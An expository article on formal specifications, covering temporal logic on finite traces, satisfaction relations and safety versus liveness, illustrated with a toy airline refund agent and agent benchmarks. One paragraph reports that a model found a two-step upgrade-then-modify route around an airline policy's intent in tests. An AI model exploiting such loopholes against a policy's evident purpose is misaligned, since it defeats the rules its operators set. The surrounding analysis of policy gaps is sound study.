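# Formal specifications: how their syntax and semantics support proof and compliance checking, and how they apply to software agents

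## Specifications, traces and the refund agent used as an example

A formal specification describes a system in a language with a fixed grammar and a fixed mathematical meaning, so whether a system satisfies it does not depend on who reads it. Engineers write formal specifications for processors, network protocols and aircraft software, and more recently for software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by choosing their own actions. People can use a specification to prove that a system will behave correctly, and machines can use it to check whether the system does.

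*Specifying Systems* (Lamport, 2002) defines a specification as "a written description of what a system is supposed to do". *A Specifier's Introduction to Formal Methods* (Wing, 1990) treats it as a contract between the people who want a system, those who describe it and those who build it.

Formal specification grew out of attempts to prove programs correct. In 1967 Robert Floyd attached logical conditions to the points of a flowchart and showed how to prove that each condition holds whenever execution reaches its point. In 1969 Tony Hoare turned this into axioms and rules for program text. Both methods suit programs that start, compute a result and stop. In 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed using temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "eventually", to describe programs that run indefinitely, such as operating systems. During the same decade, groups in Vienna and Oxford developed VDM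 and Z, languages that describe a system through sets, functions and relations. Lamport found Pnueli's logic ideal for some properties of a system and awkward for others, so in the late 1980s he devised a variant, TLA, that makes it practical to describe a whole system in a single formula. He built the full language TLA+ on it. In the late 1990s Daniel Jackson's group at MIT developed Alloy, a small language with a tool that automatically searches for counterexamples.

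### What programs, tests and written policies leave out

A program also has a fixed grammar, and Wing counts any programming language with a well-defined meaning as a specification language. But using a program as its own description is a problem because it fixes how everything happens. Wing considers "Run it and see" the most exasperating answer to the question "What does it do?" Someone who reads the code instead learns what the system does, including its bugs, but has nothing to check that behavior against.

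A specification gives the conditions that must hold and leaves all other choices to the builder. It can also restrict those choices unnecessarily. Wing's example is a specification that describes a set by recording the order in which elements were added. Users of a set can't observe that order, but including it in the specification favours an ordered list over a hash table.

A test suite compares a program's results with the expected ones, but only for particular cases. Somebody has to work out those expected results from an idea of correct behaviour that the tests themselves do not contain. Wing points out that tests may exercise every path through the code and still fail to reveal a path that the programmer forgot to write.

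A company's written policy comes much closer. It lists conditions, leaves the method to the employee, and covers cases that nobody has tried yet, but it lacks a fixed meaning. Wing does not count any language that incorporates English as formal, because natural languages are inherently ambiguous and a formal specification has exactly one meaning.

### States, actions, traces and properties

A state is an assignment of values to variables. Lamport introduces the idea with the earth and the moon, whose state at any time consists of their positions and velocities, which change continuously. He notes that a computer's state can be treated as changing in separate steps, so one run of a computer system can be represented as a sequence of states. An action is whatever takes the system from one state to the next.

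A trace is the sequence of actions or states in one run. Lamport and many others call this a "behaviour". Wing observes that some methods record only states, some only events, and some both.

A property is a set of traces, namely those that are acceptable in some respect. The rule "never pay out too much", for example, is the set of traces in which the agent never pays out too much. A run complies with a rule if its trace is in the rule's set, and one rule guarantees another if its set lies inside the other's. The blog post *Formal specs as sets of behaviors* (2025) illustrates membership with a counter. Creating the counter, incrementing it once and reading 4 is a valid trace, but it is outside the set of correct ones.

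All this also applies to software agents. An agent takes in information about its surroundings and uses it to choose its next action. Many agents act through tools, which are functions provided by other software. A tool call is one use of a tool, specified by the tool's name and its arguments. In a language-model agent, a large language model produces the call, and ordinary software executes it and returns the result. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives matching definitions of state and action. The state holds the database records, the conversation so far and the system's configuration. An action is a tool call with its arguments filled in, such as cancelling reservation R123 with a refund. These definitions don't depend on how the agent makes its choices, so they fit a short script of if-statements as well as a language model.

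### The refund agent

Suppose that an airline runs an agent with four tools:

- verify(customer) confirms who the customer is.
- lookup(r) returns the record of reservation r.
- cancel(r) cancels reservation r.
- refund(r, amount) pays the amount back to the customer.

The refund agent resembles the airline agents that researchers use for testing, but it is smaller. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists fourteen tools for the airline agent of τ²-bench, a benchmark that puts agents in conversation with simulated customers. The written policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025) limits that agent to one tool call at a time, so its run is a sequence. The policy in the earlier *τ-bench* (2024) includes a warning that the cancellation tool's software does not check whether a cancellation is allowed. The refund agent's tools also lack this kind of check and execute any call they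 receive.

Reservation 7 cost 120. The airline lays down four rules.

1. The agent refunds a reservation only after looking it up.
2. Total refunds on a reservation never exceed the price the customer paid.
3. A refund eventually follows every cancellation.
4. What one customer's session shows does not depend on other customers' records.

Three traces will serve to try them out.

- Trace A: verify(customer), lookup(7), cancel(7), refund(7, 120).
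- Trace B: verify(customer), cancel(7), refund(7, 120).
- Trace C: verify(customer), lookup(7), cancel(7).

Trace B is trace A without the lookup, and trace C is trace A up to the cancellation. Each action in trace A changes the state as follows:

| Action | Customer verified | Reservation 7 looked up | Status of reservation 7 | Refunded so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | no | no | booked | 0 |
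| verify(customer) | yes | no | booked | 0 |
| lookup(7) | yes | yes | booked | 0 |
| cancel(7) | yes | yes | cancelled | 0 |
| refund(7, 120) | yes | yes | cancelled | 120 |

Trace A satisfies rules 1, 2 and 3. It refunds the full amount rule 2 allows, so any further refund would break that rule. Trace B breaks rule 1 at its last action and satisfies rules 2 and 3. Trace C satisfies rules 1 and 2, but whether it satisfies rule 3 depends on whether the run is over. If the agent has stopped for good, the trace breaks rule 3, and the customer has lost both the seat and the money. If the agent is still running, the trace has not broken the rule, because it can still continue as trace A.

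A single trace cannot show whether the agent follows rule 4. Testing the rule requires comparing two sessions in which the same customer makes the same requests but other customers' records differ, and checking whether the customer's screen also differs.

The traces also show how a sensible test can miss a violation. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models build agents, scores an airline agent on 50 cases. The agent passes a case if the reservations database ends in exactly the right state and the customer has received every fact that the case requires. A language model also judges whether the agent followed the policy, but that judgement has zero weight in the score. Because a lookup doesn't change the database, traces A and B end with identical records, and a check of the final state alone cannot distinguish the careful agent from the careless one.

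Checking each action as it occurs catches more violations, but not all of them. Choi and colleagues model a policy as a function that takes a state and a tool call and returns either "permit" or "deny". Rules 1 and 2 fit this form easily if the state records past lookups and refunds, but Rule 3 does not. Every action in trace C should be permitted, and if the run ends there, the fault is that a required action is missing.

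Writing the rules down also shows what they omit. None of the four rules mentions verify, so an agent can satisfy rules 1, 2 and 3 by looking up reservation 7, cancelling it and refunding 120 to a caller it never identified. An agent that calls no tools and sends every customer the same apology satisfies all four. Wing accepts that specifications are usually incomplete but wants the omissions to be intentional, and the missing verification here looks like an oversight.

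### Cases that the English leaves open

The four rules are harder to apply than their wording suggests. Rule 1, for example, is ambiguous about whether the lookup must happen in the same session as the refund. Suppose the customer called yesterday, the agent looked up reservation 7 during that call, and today's session is trace B. Today's refund complies if yesterday's lookup counts, but violates the rule if only a lookup in the same session counts. Both readings are reasonable, since the airline may merely want the agent to have seen the record at some point, or it may want the agent to act on a record that is still current.

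The amount of history in a trace may be enough to check one rule but not another. If each trace covers one session and each session starts its refund total at zero, an agent can refund 120 on Monday and another 120 on Tuesday without either trace breaking rule 2. Checking rule 2 requires the reservation's entire past, or at least a starting state that includes the amount already refunded.

Read literally, the word "eventually" in rule 3 sets no deadline, so a refund after ten years complies. The policy in *τ-bench* differs because it requires the money to reach the customer in 5 to 7 business days. A cancellation with no refund by the eighth business day breaks that policy, and an observer can identify when the violation occurs. Rule 3 also doesn't specify an amount, so a refund of 1 on a ticket that cost 120 satisfies it.

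It may also be unclear whether a rejected call counts as a refund. Suppose the payment system rejects refund(7, 120) and the agent tries again successfully. The calls total 240, but only 120 is refunded. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) reports the same gap in τ²-bench's retail policy, which allows an agent to call certain tools only "once per order" but does not specify whether a failed attempt uses up the one call.

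Cao's audit gives some idea of how common such gaps are. Cao read the airline and retail policies clause by clause, before examining any agent's run, and identified 17 points at which a competent agent could defend more than one action. Fifteen were in the airline policy, and seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on such a point. Three models (GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3) succeeded in 37% of their runs on those seven tasks and in 51% of their runs on the rest. Seven tasks is a small sample, and the unclear tasks might simply be harder. Cao argues that difficulty doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-5, the strongest of the three on the clear tasks, had the largest drop in success rate on the unclear ones, about 32 percentage points compared with roughly 5 for each of the others.

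One of the disputed points is whether an agent may upgrade a passenger from basic economy and then modify the flight. Under the airline policy, a passenger may not modify a basic economy flight but may change cabin, and passengers in other cabins may modify their flights. Each step is permitted, but the policy does not specify whether the sequence is. Cao reports that the maintainers of τ³-bench, the benchmark's next version, allowed the two-step route in one task and refused it in another under the same clause.

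*Claude Opus 4.5*, a Substack post by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of how the model discovered this route in the company's own tests. According to that account, the behaviour disappeared once the policy stated explicitly that it aimed to prevent any path to a modification. The new wording is a condition on traces, written in English, because it restricts whole sequences of actions rather than single actions, as the original clauses did.

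We can close the gaps in the refund agent's rules by choosing definitions. A trace covers only one session, and reservation 7 has no refunds from before that session. A lookup counts if it comes earlier in the same trace. A refund counts when the payment goes through. It must be for the reservation that the agent cancelled, and it can be any positive amount. "Eventually" sets no deadline. Under these definitions, trace B breaks rule 1 regardless of earlier sessions, and the agent can still bring trace C into compliance until the session ends. An airline might well prefer other definitions, but it has to choose some before anyone can prove or check compliance.

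## Syntax, semantics and the relation of satisfaction

A formal specification language defines the meaning of every sentence that can be written in it, whereas the airline's definitions of "lookup", "refund" and "eventually" cover only four sentences. Wing defines such a language as a triple of a syntactic domain, a semantic domain and a satisfaction relation. The syntactic domain is the set of well-formed specifications, and the semantic domain is the set of objects they can describe. The satisfaction relation determines which specifications are true of which objects. Logicians write it as ⊨, with the object on the left, so "trace A ⊨ rule 1" means that trace A satisfies rule 1.

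A specification denotes the set of all objects that satisfy it. If the objects are traces, that set is a property. Wing's simplest example is Backus-Naur form, a notation for grammars. Here the specifications are grammars, the objects are strings, and a string satisfies a grammar if the grammar generates it. Take this grammar:

S ::= ab | aSb

The grammar S ::= ab | aSb means that an S is either "ab" or an "a", another S and a "b", in that order. The string aabb satisfies it, because removing the outer a and b leaves ab, but the string aab does not. The grammar denotes the infinite set ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. The longer grammar S ::= ab | aabb | aSb denotes the same set, so specifications with different syntax can have the same meaning.

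Checking syntax requires no knowledge of meaning. In Wing's example from logic, ∀x. P(x) ⇒ Q(x) ("everything that is P is Q") is well formed, but ∀x. ⇒ P(x) ⇒ Q(x) is not, because ⇒ needs a formula on each side. Diagrams can have syntax too, such as a rule that every arrow starts and ends at a box.

Wing finds that specification languages differ most in their semantic domains. Some describe sequences of states, while others describe trees of states, algebras or programs. Traces are suitable objects for the refund agent's rules 1, 2 and 3, but rule 4 needs sets of traces because it compares two sessions. Logics of belief and obligation need other structures. If the objects are programs, a program that satisfies a specification implements it. The agent's program satisfies rule 1 if all its possible traces do.

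One object can also satisfy different kinds of specifications. Wing imagines a library of program modules in which a logical formula specifies the procedures that sort arrays, and a diagram of calls specifies those that use a certain data type. A procedure may satisfy both. A structural specification for the refund agent could require that only one module of its code contain calls to refund. Traces can't be used to check this requirement, because a trace records the calls but not the code that made them.

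### A small temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the logic that Pnueli proposed for programs. Its usual objects are infinite traces, but a customer's session ends. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, keep Pnueli's syntax and define its meaning for traces that stop. With letters in place of their symbols, the grammar is:

φ ::= a | (¬φ) | (φ ∧ φ) | (X φ) | (φ U φ)

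Here a stands for any atom, a basic statement that is true or false at each position of a trace. The refund agent needs four atoms: verify, lookup, cancel and refund. Each is true at a position if the agent makes the call it names there. The last three concern reservation 7. The signs ¬ and ∧ mean "not" and "and", X means "next" and U means "until".

The semantics has one clause for each form in the grammar. Let π be a trace with positions numbered from 0 to last, and write π, i ⊨ φ for "φ is true at position i of π". Each condition below is necessary and sufficient.

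- π, i ⊨ a if the atom a is true at position i.
- π, i ⊨ ¬φ if φ is not true at position i.
- π, i ⊨ φ ∧ ψ if φ and ψ are both true at position i.
- π, i ⊨ X φ if i is smaller than last and φ is true at position i + 1.
- π, i ⊨ φ U ψ if ψ is true at some position j from i to last, and φ is true at every position from i up to but not including j.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0. The truth of a long formula depends only on the truth of its parts, down to the atoms.

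The other operators are abbreviations, so they need no clauses.

- φ ∨ ψ ("or") stands for ¬(¬φ ∧ ¬ψ), and φ → ψ ("implies") for ¬(φ ∧ ¬ψ).
- F φ ("eventually") stands for true U φ, where "true" is any formula that holds everywhere. It requires φ now or at some later position.
- G φ ("always") stands for ¬F¬φ. It requires φ from now to the end of the trace.
- φ W ψ ("weak until") stands for (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ. It requires φ to hold until ψ does, but ψ may never hold, and in that case φ must hold to the end.

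De Giacomo and Vardi also explain "until" in English, but they swap the two formulas, writing that φ holds at some future instant and ψ holds up to that point. Their formal clause, which fixes the meaning, correctly requires ψ to hold at the future instant and φ to hold up to that point.

The same symbol can have different semantics in different papers. De Giacomo and Vardi use U for the "until" whose second formula must eventually hold, while *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving* (2022) uses U for weak until. *A Standard Grammar for Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) proposes separate letters, U and W, to end this confusion. "Next" is also ambiguous, because the last position has no successor. *LeanLTL* (2025) distinguishes a strong next, which is false at the last position, from a weak next, which is true there. De Giacomo and Vardi's operator is the strong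 one, but a plain X in the standard grammar is the weak one. At the last position of trace A, "X refund" is therefore false in De Giacomo and Vardi's language and true in the standard grammar, although it is well formed in both.

### Rules 1 and 3 on the three traces

Rule 1, that the agent refunds a reservation only after looking it up, becomes:

(¬refund) W lookup

Rule 3, that a refund eventually follows every cancellation, becomes:

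G (cancel → F refund)

Trace A is verify, lookup, cancel, refund, at positions 0 to 3. Lookup is true at position 1, and refund is false at position 0, the only earlier position. The "until" half of the formula is therefore true, so trace A satisfies rule 1. Rule 3 requires the implication to hold at all four positions. It holds at positions 0, 1 and 3 because cancel is false there. It also holds at position 2, where cancel is true, because refund is true at position 3. Trace A therefore satisfies rule 3 as well.

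Trace B is verify, cancel, refund. No position has a lookup, so the "until" half of rule 1 is false. The other half requires that no position has a refund, but position 2 has one, so trace B violates rule 1. It satisfies rule 3 because the cancellation at position 1 has a refund after it.

Trace C is verify, lookup, cancel. It satisfies rule 1 for the same reason as trace A. It violates rule 3 because cancel is true at position 2, so there must be a refund at position 2 or later, but position 2 is the last position and has no refund.

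The weak until matters in sessions that have neither a lookup nor a refund. If a customer identifies herself and hangs up, the trace consists of verify alone. The strong until would be false because there is no lookup, so the agent would be at fault even though it made no refund. The weak until is true because no position has a refund.

Grouping the first formula as ¬(refund W lookup) also changes the rule. Trace B contains no lookup and does not consist entirely of refunds, so "refund W lookup" is false on it and the negation is true. The misbracketed formula therefore accepts Trace B, which rule 1 should exclude.

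This small language cannot express everything the airline wants. Its atoms carry no numbers, so rule 2 needs an extra atom that is true while total refunds stay within the price. *LeanLTL* describes an extension, LTLfMT, that allows formulas from another theory in place of atoms. If that theory is arithmetic, the formula could include the sum. De Giacomo and Vardi show that no formula of LTL on finite traces can require a trace to have even length. They add regular expressions to the logic to remove that limit, with almost no extra computation.

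### Complete traces and traces that may continue

So far, each trace has been treated as a whole session, but while an agent is still running, the observed trace is only the beginning of a longer one. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) studies LTL₃, a reading of LTL for this situation. LTL₃ keeps the infinite traces of Pnueli's logic and gives a finite beginning one of three answers. A formula is true of the beginning if every infinite continuation satisfies it, false if no continuation does, and undecided otherwise.

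On this reading, trace C leaves rule 3 undecided, because the agent may still pay the refund or may never pay it. The same formula was false on the completed trace, and only the satisfaction relation has changed.

| Trace | Rule 1, session over | Rule 1, session may continue | Rule 3, session over | Rule 3, session may continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | true | true | undecided |
| B | false | false | true | undecided |
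| C | true | true | false | undecided |

Although the customer already has the money in traces A and B, their entries in the last column are correct because the semantics counts every sequence of calls as a continuation, sensible or not. In one continuation, the agent cancels reservation 7 a second time and never refunds it. The formula alone does not rule that out, though a description of the reservation system could.

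A session that ends can also be treated as an infinite trace. In *A Formal Basis for the Specification of Concurrent Systems*, Lamport (2000) represents a halted program as one that forever repeats a step that changes nothing, since an observer cannot tell a halted program from one that does nothing. Trace C extended in this way still contains no refund, so rule 3 is false on it, as it was on the finite trace.

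The answers for a formula's parts do not always determine the answer for the whole. "F refund ∨ G ¬refund" means that a refund either happens at some point or never happens, which is true of every trace. Before the agent's first call, both halves are undecided but the whole is already true. The halves of "F refund ∨ F lookup" are also undecided at that point, and so is the whole. A truth table for "or" therefore cannot give the right answer in both cases, which had led earlier researchers to claim that LTL₃ could have no clause-by-clause semantics. Amjad and colleagues give it one by assigning sets of traces to each formula instead of answers. Their clause for "or" takes the union of the two sets and adds every finite beginning whose infinite continuations all lie in that union. They checked their proofs in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

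Applying the completed-trace clauses to a running session would avoid the third answer. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) criticises a logic that uses them for provisional verdicts, because the results can be rather arbitrary. Rule 3 would be true until the cancellation, false immediately after it and true again after the refund, so the verdict would depend on when someone checked. Nested operators make a formula's meanings on finite and infinite traces differ further. De Giacomo and Vardi show that "G F refund" is true of a finite trace exactly when its last position has a refund, whereas on an infinite trace it requires infinitely many refunds.

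### Ambiguity, inconsistency, omission and excess

Wing uses the triple to define several virtues and faults of specifications. A specification is unambiguous if it denotes exactly one set of objects. The formula "(¬refund) U lookup" is ambiguous if the page does not identify its language, because a session consisting only of verify satisfies it if U is the weak until but violates it if U is the strong until. Choosing a satisfaction relation removes the ambiguity, since any such relation pairs each specification with exactly one set of objects, possibly empty. A text is therefore ambiguous only if its triple has not been fixed.

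A specification is consistent if at least one object satisfies it. Suppose the airline keeps rule 3 and adds a rule that the agent never pays refunds. The two rules are consistent, even though they look contradictory, because any session without a cancellation satisfies both. If the airline also requires every session to include a cancellation, the rules become inconsistent and no agent could comply with them.

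A machine can find such conflicts. De Giacomo and Vardi classify deciding whether any finite trace satisfies an LTL formula as PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can do this with memory that grows only polynomially with the formula, but every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. According to *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026), limiting the length of the traces lowers the difficulty to NP-complete, like that of many scheduling and routing problems that computers solve routinely.

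An incomplete specification leaves something open. Wing gives three reasons why this is normal: specifiers want to give builders freedom, they cannot foresee every situation, and they develop specifications gradually. The refund rules let the agent verify the customer before or after the lookup, and the airline may be glad to leave that choice to the builder. But the rules also allow the trace verify, lookup, refund(7, 120), which gives the customer the money without cancelling the seat. This trace satisfies the rules because the lookup precedes the refund, the amount is within the price, and rule 3 requires nothing when the agent cancels nothing.

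Over-specification, which Wing calls implementation bias, is a constraint on something that cannot be observed from outside. For example, a rule might require the agent to add up earlier refunds in order of date. The total is the same in any order, so the rule excludes some programs without excluding any trace. The LTL above cannot express this rule because its atoms are tool calls, so the choice of semantic domain prevents some over-specification.

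### Lists of properties and state machines

The rules so far are properties, and an agent must satisfy all of them. A specification can also describe the agent as a machine, with variables, their starting values and the steps that can change them. In the version below, a prime marks a variable's value after a step, as in Z and TLA+. Any variable that a step does not mention stays the same.

- Start: looked = no, status = booked, paid = 0.
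- Lookup: looked′ = yes.
- Cancel: status = booked and status′ = cancelled.
- Refund(x): looked = yes, status = cancelled, x > 0, paid + x ≤ 120 and paid′ = paid + x.

Verify changes none of the three variables, so the machine allows it at any time. Trace A fits the description. Trace B stops fitting at its last call, because Refund requires looked = yes and the value is still no. Trace C fits, because the description limits which steps can occur but does not require any step to occur. To exclude trace C, the writer must add a condition such as rule 3.

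Wing calls languages in this style model-oriented and counts VDM and Z among them, though writers can also use Z to list properties. Temporal logic and Larch are property-oriented. In her example of a table that maps keys to values, the Z and VDM specifications represent the table as a mathematical mapping, so the order in which a program inserts two different keys makes no difference, and the writer doesn't have to specify this. In Larch, the writer supplies equations that imply it. TLA+ describes steps as above and adds temporal formulas for what must eventually happen. In Alloy, the writer describes states with sets and relations, then adds constraints that must always hold.

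Lamport argues that constructive descriptions, which give rules for generating traces, do not differ in kind from axiomatic ones, which give conditions that traces must meet. He calls the distinction "illusory". As an example, he takes a program that sets y to 7 and then sets x to x² + y, and rewrites it as axioms: execution begins at the first statement, a step from there sets y to 7 and moves to the second statement, and so on. These axioms are true of exactly the program's traces. He asks the reader to treat a program as a filter that excludes incorrect behaviour. Each of the four lines of the refund machine is likewise a formula that a trace either meets or fails. However, some axioms do not provide rules for generating traces. Rule 3, for example, requires a refund at some point without determining any particular next step.

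Lamport later found that the styles differ a great deal for the people who use them. In *Temporal Logic*, Lamport (2010) recalls watching two colleagues spend days trying to specify a simple first-in, first-out queue as a list of temporal properties. He concluded that people cannot understand what a conjunction of separate properties implies. Engineers had also specified the memory of the Alpha processor by a list of properties, and one of his colleagues found that the published list allowed a write to store an arbitrary value, which a later read would then justify.

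These are anecdotes from one expert, and they do not conflict with his formal argument, which concerns only the sets that specifications denote. The refund rules are a small example that supports him. Nothing in the list draws attention to the customer who keeps both seat and money, but anyone who writes the Refund step sees the status variable and has to decide whether it matters. However, the machine's requirement that status = cancelled also forbids a goodwill payment to a passenger whose flight was late, a restriction the airline never asked for.

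### Two senses of "model"

Engineers would call the refund machine a model because it is a simplified description of the agent. Logicians use the word for something on the other side of the satisfaction relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* defines a model of a sentence as an interpretation that makes the sentence true. "He is killing all of them" is neither true nor false until someone specifies what "he" and "them" refer to. If "he" is a pigeon-keeper, "them" refers to the birds in his loft, and he is killing them all, that interpretation is a model of the sentence. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* also uses the word this way, calling a trace that satisfies a formula a model of it. In this sense, Trace A is a model of rule 1, even though it is not a simplified description of anything.

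The logicians' sense of "model" connects with Wing's triple, because the class of all models of a sentence is the set of objects it denotes. This sense also explains a second use of ⊨, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a misfortune. When the left side is a specification instead of an object, T ⊨ φ means that every model of T is also a model of φ. For example, G ¬refund ⊨ (¬refund) W lookup, since an agent that never pays refunds never pays one before a lookup. Inference rules let people establish such facts without examining the models one by one.

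Model checking uses both senses of "model". The engineer describes the system in a model, and the algorithm determines whether that description is a model of the formula, meaning that the formula is true of it.

### Programs, tests, prompts and constitutions

A programming language with a defined meaning fits Wing's triple. The syntactic domain is the set of valid program texts, the objects are traces, and a trace satisfies a program if the program can produce it. *Conjoining Specifications* (2016) treats programs as low-level specifications and writes them in the same logic as high-level ones. So a short script that handles refunds could serve as a specification for a language-model agent, but a strict one. If the script always verifies first, an agent that starts by looking up the reservation violates the specification, even though no airline rule forbids that order.

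A test suite also counts as a formal specification if every test gives a definite result. Its objects are programs, and a program satisfies the suite by passing all the tests. But a suite can accept programs it should reject. If its tests inspect only the final database, the agent that produced trace B satisfies it. Many agents built on language models also choose their actions partly at random, so they may pass a test on one run and fail it on the next. The suite then has no definite set of agents that satisfy it, unless it is applied to single runs or specifies how often an agent must pass.

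A controlled English can be formal by Wing's own definition, despite Wing's claim that a language which incorporates English cannot be. For example, a language might allow only two sentence patterns, "No X before Y" and "Every X leads to Y", and always translate them as (¬X) W Y and G (X → F Y). "No refund before lookup" is then an English sentence with exactly one meaning, that of rule 1. The language meets Wing's definition because it has a grammar, a set of objects and a satisfaction relation. It avoids the ambiguity of English as a whole because the translation fixes the meaning of each sentence.

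Her claim does hold for many languages that restrict English without fixing its meaning completely. *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (2015) covers 100 English-based languages and finds them spread widely between natural and formal languages, differing in precision and three other dimensions. Her worry also applies to readers, because the familiar words that make a formal sentence easier to read can also mislead them. Someone who knows English but not the translation may take "leads to" to mean "leads promptly to", even though the formula allows a delay of ten years.

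A system prompt is the written instructions that a developer gives a language model before the conversation starts. Its syntax allows any text, and nobody has defined which traces satisfy "be helpful, but follow the refund policy". A developer could define a satisfaction relation from the agent's own behaviour, so that a trace satisfies the prompt if the agent can produce it under that prompt. This relation is definite once the software and its settings are fixed, but it would count whatever the agent did as compliance, so the agent could never disobey its instructions.

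Another candidate for the satisfaction relation is a second language model that judges each trace against the prompt, with its parameters frozen and randomness turned off. This meets Wing's definition, which accepts any relation between two sets. But rewording the prompt could change the verdict even when the meaning stays the same to an English reader, and in general the only way to learn the verdict on a trace is to run the judge. By contrast, a person can use the five clauses of LTL to work out on paper that every trace without a refund satisfies rule 1. Wing writes that the more explicitly a method's language is defined, the better defined the method is, and this judge leaves the rule implicit in billions of parameters.

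A written constitution for a language model sets out values such as honesty and the avoidance of harm, and their priorities, in prose. It fails the definition for the same reasons as a system prompt. Developers could replace some of its sentences with formulas, such as "G ¬call" for a flat prohibition on a particular tool call. But "harm" corresponds to no atom in a trace of tool calls, so someone would have to decide which traces contain harm before a formula could forbid it. The writers of a constitution may prefer to leave that decision to the language model's judgement, because they want the document to cover requests that nobody has listed. The refund agent's four atoms, for example, do not distinguish a customer who asks about the weather from one who asks for help with a fraud.

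## The kinds of property a specification can state

While a session may still continue, trace B has already broken rule 1, but trace C does not yet show whether rule 3 is met. Rule 1 is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens, and rule 3 is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. Lamport named both kinds in 1977.

### Safety and liveness

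Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined both ideas precisely in *Defining Liveness*. Like Lamport, they let a finished run repeat its final state forever, so all their traces are infinite. Let P be a property, α a finite beginning, β an infinite continuation, and αβ the trace made of α followed by β.

- P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning α such that αβ is outside P for every β.
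- P is a liveness property if for every finite beginning α there is some β such that αβ is in P.

Rule 1 is a safety property, because once a trace contains a refund with no earlier lookup, no continuation can satisfy the rule. Rule 2 is also a safety property, because once the total exceeds the price of 120, nothing later in the trace can undo the violation. Rule 3 is a liveness property, because any finite beginning can still satisfy it by continuing with a refund and no further cancellations. Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç explain in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* that a finite beginning can always falsify a safety property but can never falsify a liveness property. A monitor can therefore catch a breach of rule 1 during a session but not a breach of rule 3.

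The definitions require a bad thing to happen at an identifiable point but allow a good thing to be spread over the whole trace. Starvation freedom, for example, requires a process to make progress infinitely often.

Alpern and Schneider argue that no definition of liveness could be broader than theirs. If some beginning had no acceptable continuation, that beginning would be a bad thing, and the property would be partly a safety property. They also reject narrower definitions such as absolute liveness, which requires that any acceptable trace remain acceptable when it follows any finite beginning. Rule 3 fails this test. A session without cancellations or refunds satisfies the rule, but the same session placed after trace C leaves the customer unpaid. They consider absolute liveness too narrow because it excludes "every request eventually gets a response," a standard example of liveness.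 They concede that nobody can prove a definition of such loose ideas correct.

"Safety" in this sense has no special connection with harm. A ban on greeting customers with "Hi" is a safety property, and a duty to report fraud eventually is a liveness property. Some writers on language-model agents use the word more loosely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety property of an agent's plan as a formula of LTL or either of two related logics, so rule 3 would count as one.

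### A refund within ten steps

Suppose the airline replaces rule 3 with "a refund follows every cancellation within ten steps". The new rule is a safety property, even though it requires something good to happen, as a liveness property does. If the agent cancels at position 2 and positions 3 to 12 contain no refund, the agent has broken the rule, and a later refund can't undo the violation. Every violation contains such a stretch of ten positions, so a finite beginning is always enough to detect it.

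Henzinger describes the same shift for real time in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (1992). That a response eventually comes is a classical liveness property, but that it comes within a fixed time has many characteristics of a safety property. He attributes this to the implicit "liveliness" of time, which keeps passing whatever the system does.

To be a safety property, the ten-step rule also needs a step count that keeps advancing. An agent that hangs after cancelling makes no more calls, but the count still reaches ten because a halted run repeats its final state. If only tool calls counted as steps, the hung agent would never reach the tenth step. Its trace would break the rule because it contains no refund, yet every finite beginning of that trace could still continue with a refund in time, so the rule would not be a safety property.

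Replacing "eventually" with a deadline, however long, changes the rule. For example, an agent that always pays at the eleventh step satisfies rule 3 but breaks the ten-step version.

### Every property combines safety and liveness

Some properties are neither safety nor liveness properties. The formula (¬refund) U lookup, with the strong until, requires a lookup at some point and no refund before it. Trace B violates the formula in a way that no continuation can fix, so the formula is not a liveness property. It is not a safety property either, because a session in which the agent verifies the customer and then does nothing forever violates it, even though every finite beginning of that session could still continue with a lookup. The formula is equivalent to the conjunction of (¬refund) W lookup, which is a safety property, and F lookup, which is a liveness property.

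Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The proof uses the closure of P, written cl(P), which is the set of traces whose every finite beginning has some continuation in P. A trace in cl(P) never reaches a point of no return, though it may still fail to be in P. The theorem follows from this equation:

P = cl(P) ∩ (P ∪ complement of cl(P))

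1. The closure contains P. If a trace is in P, each of its finite beginnings has a continuation in P, namely the rest of that trace.
2. The closure is a safety property. A trace outside cl(P) has a finite beginning with no continuation in P. Every other trace with that beginning is outside cl(P) for the same reason, so the beginning is beyond repair.
3. The set P ∪ complement of cl(P) is a liveness property. Take any finite beginning. If it has a continuation in P, the resulting trace is in the set. If it has none, every continuation gives a trace outside cl(P), which is also in the set.
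4. The intersection is P. A trace in P belongs to both sets, by step 1. A trace in both sets is inside cl(P), so it can belong to the other set only by being in P.

Alpern and Schneider use the same two sets but argue from topology, where safety properties are the closed sets and liveness properties are the dense sets. The set of all traces is the only property that is both a safety property and a liveness property.

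The construction splits (¬refund) U lookup into its closure, (¬refund) W lookup, and a liveness half, F (lookup ∨ refund). The liveness half contains the traces that satisfy the original formula and adds those in which a refund comes before any lookup. Trace B therefore satisfies the liveness half even though it breaks the original formula. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) describes the added traces as "excess junk" that turns a property into a liveness property and that the safety half then removes. F lookup would also work as the liveness half here, so the decomposition is not unique.

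The theorem also applies to the rules taken together, and their combined safety half contains a prohibition the airline did not write. Suppose trace A continues with a second call to cancel(7). Rule 3 now requires another refund, but rule 2 forbids one because the customer has already received the full 120. The agent has not yet broken either rule, but no continuation satisfies both. The closure of the combined rules excludes every trace that begins this way, so the safety half forbids cancelling a reservation again after refunding its full price.

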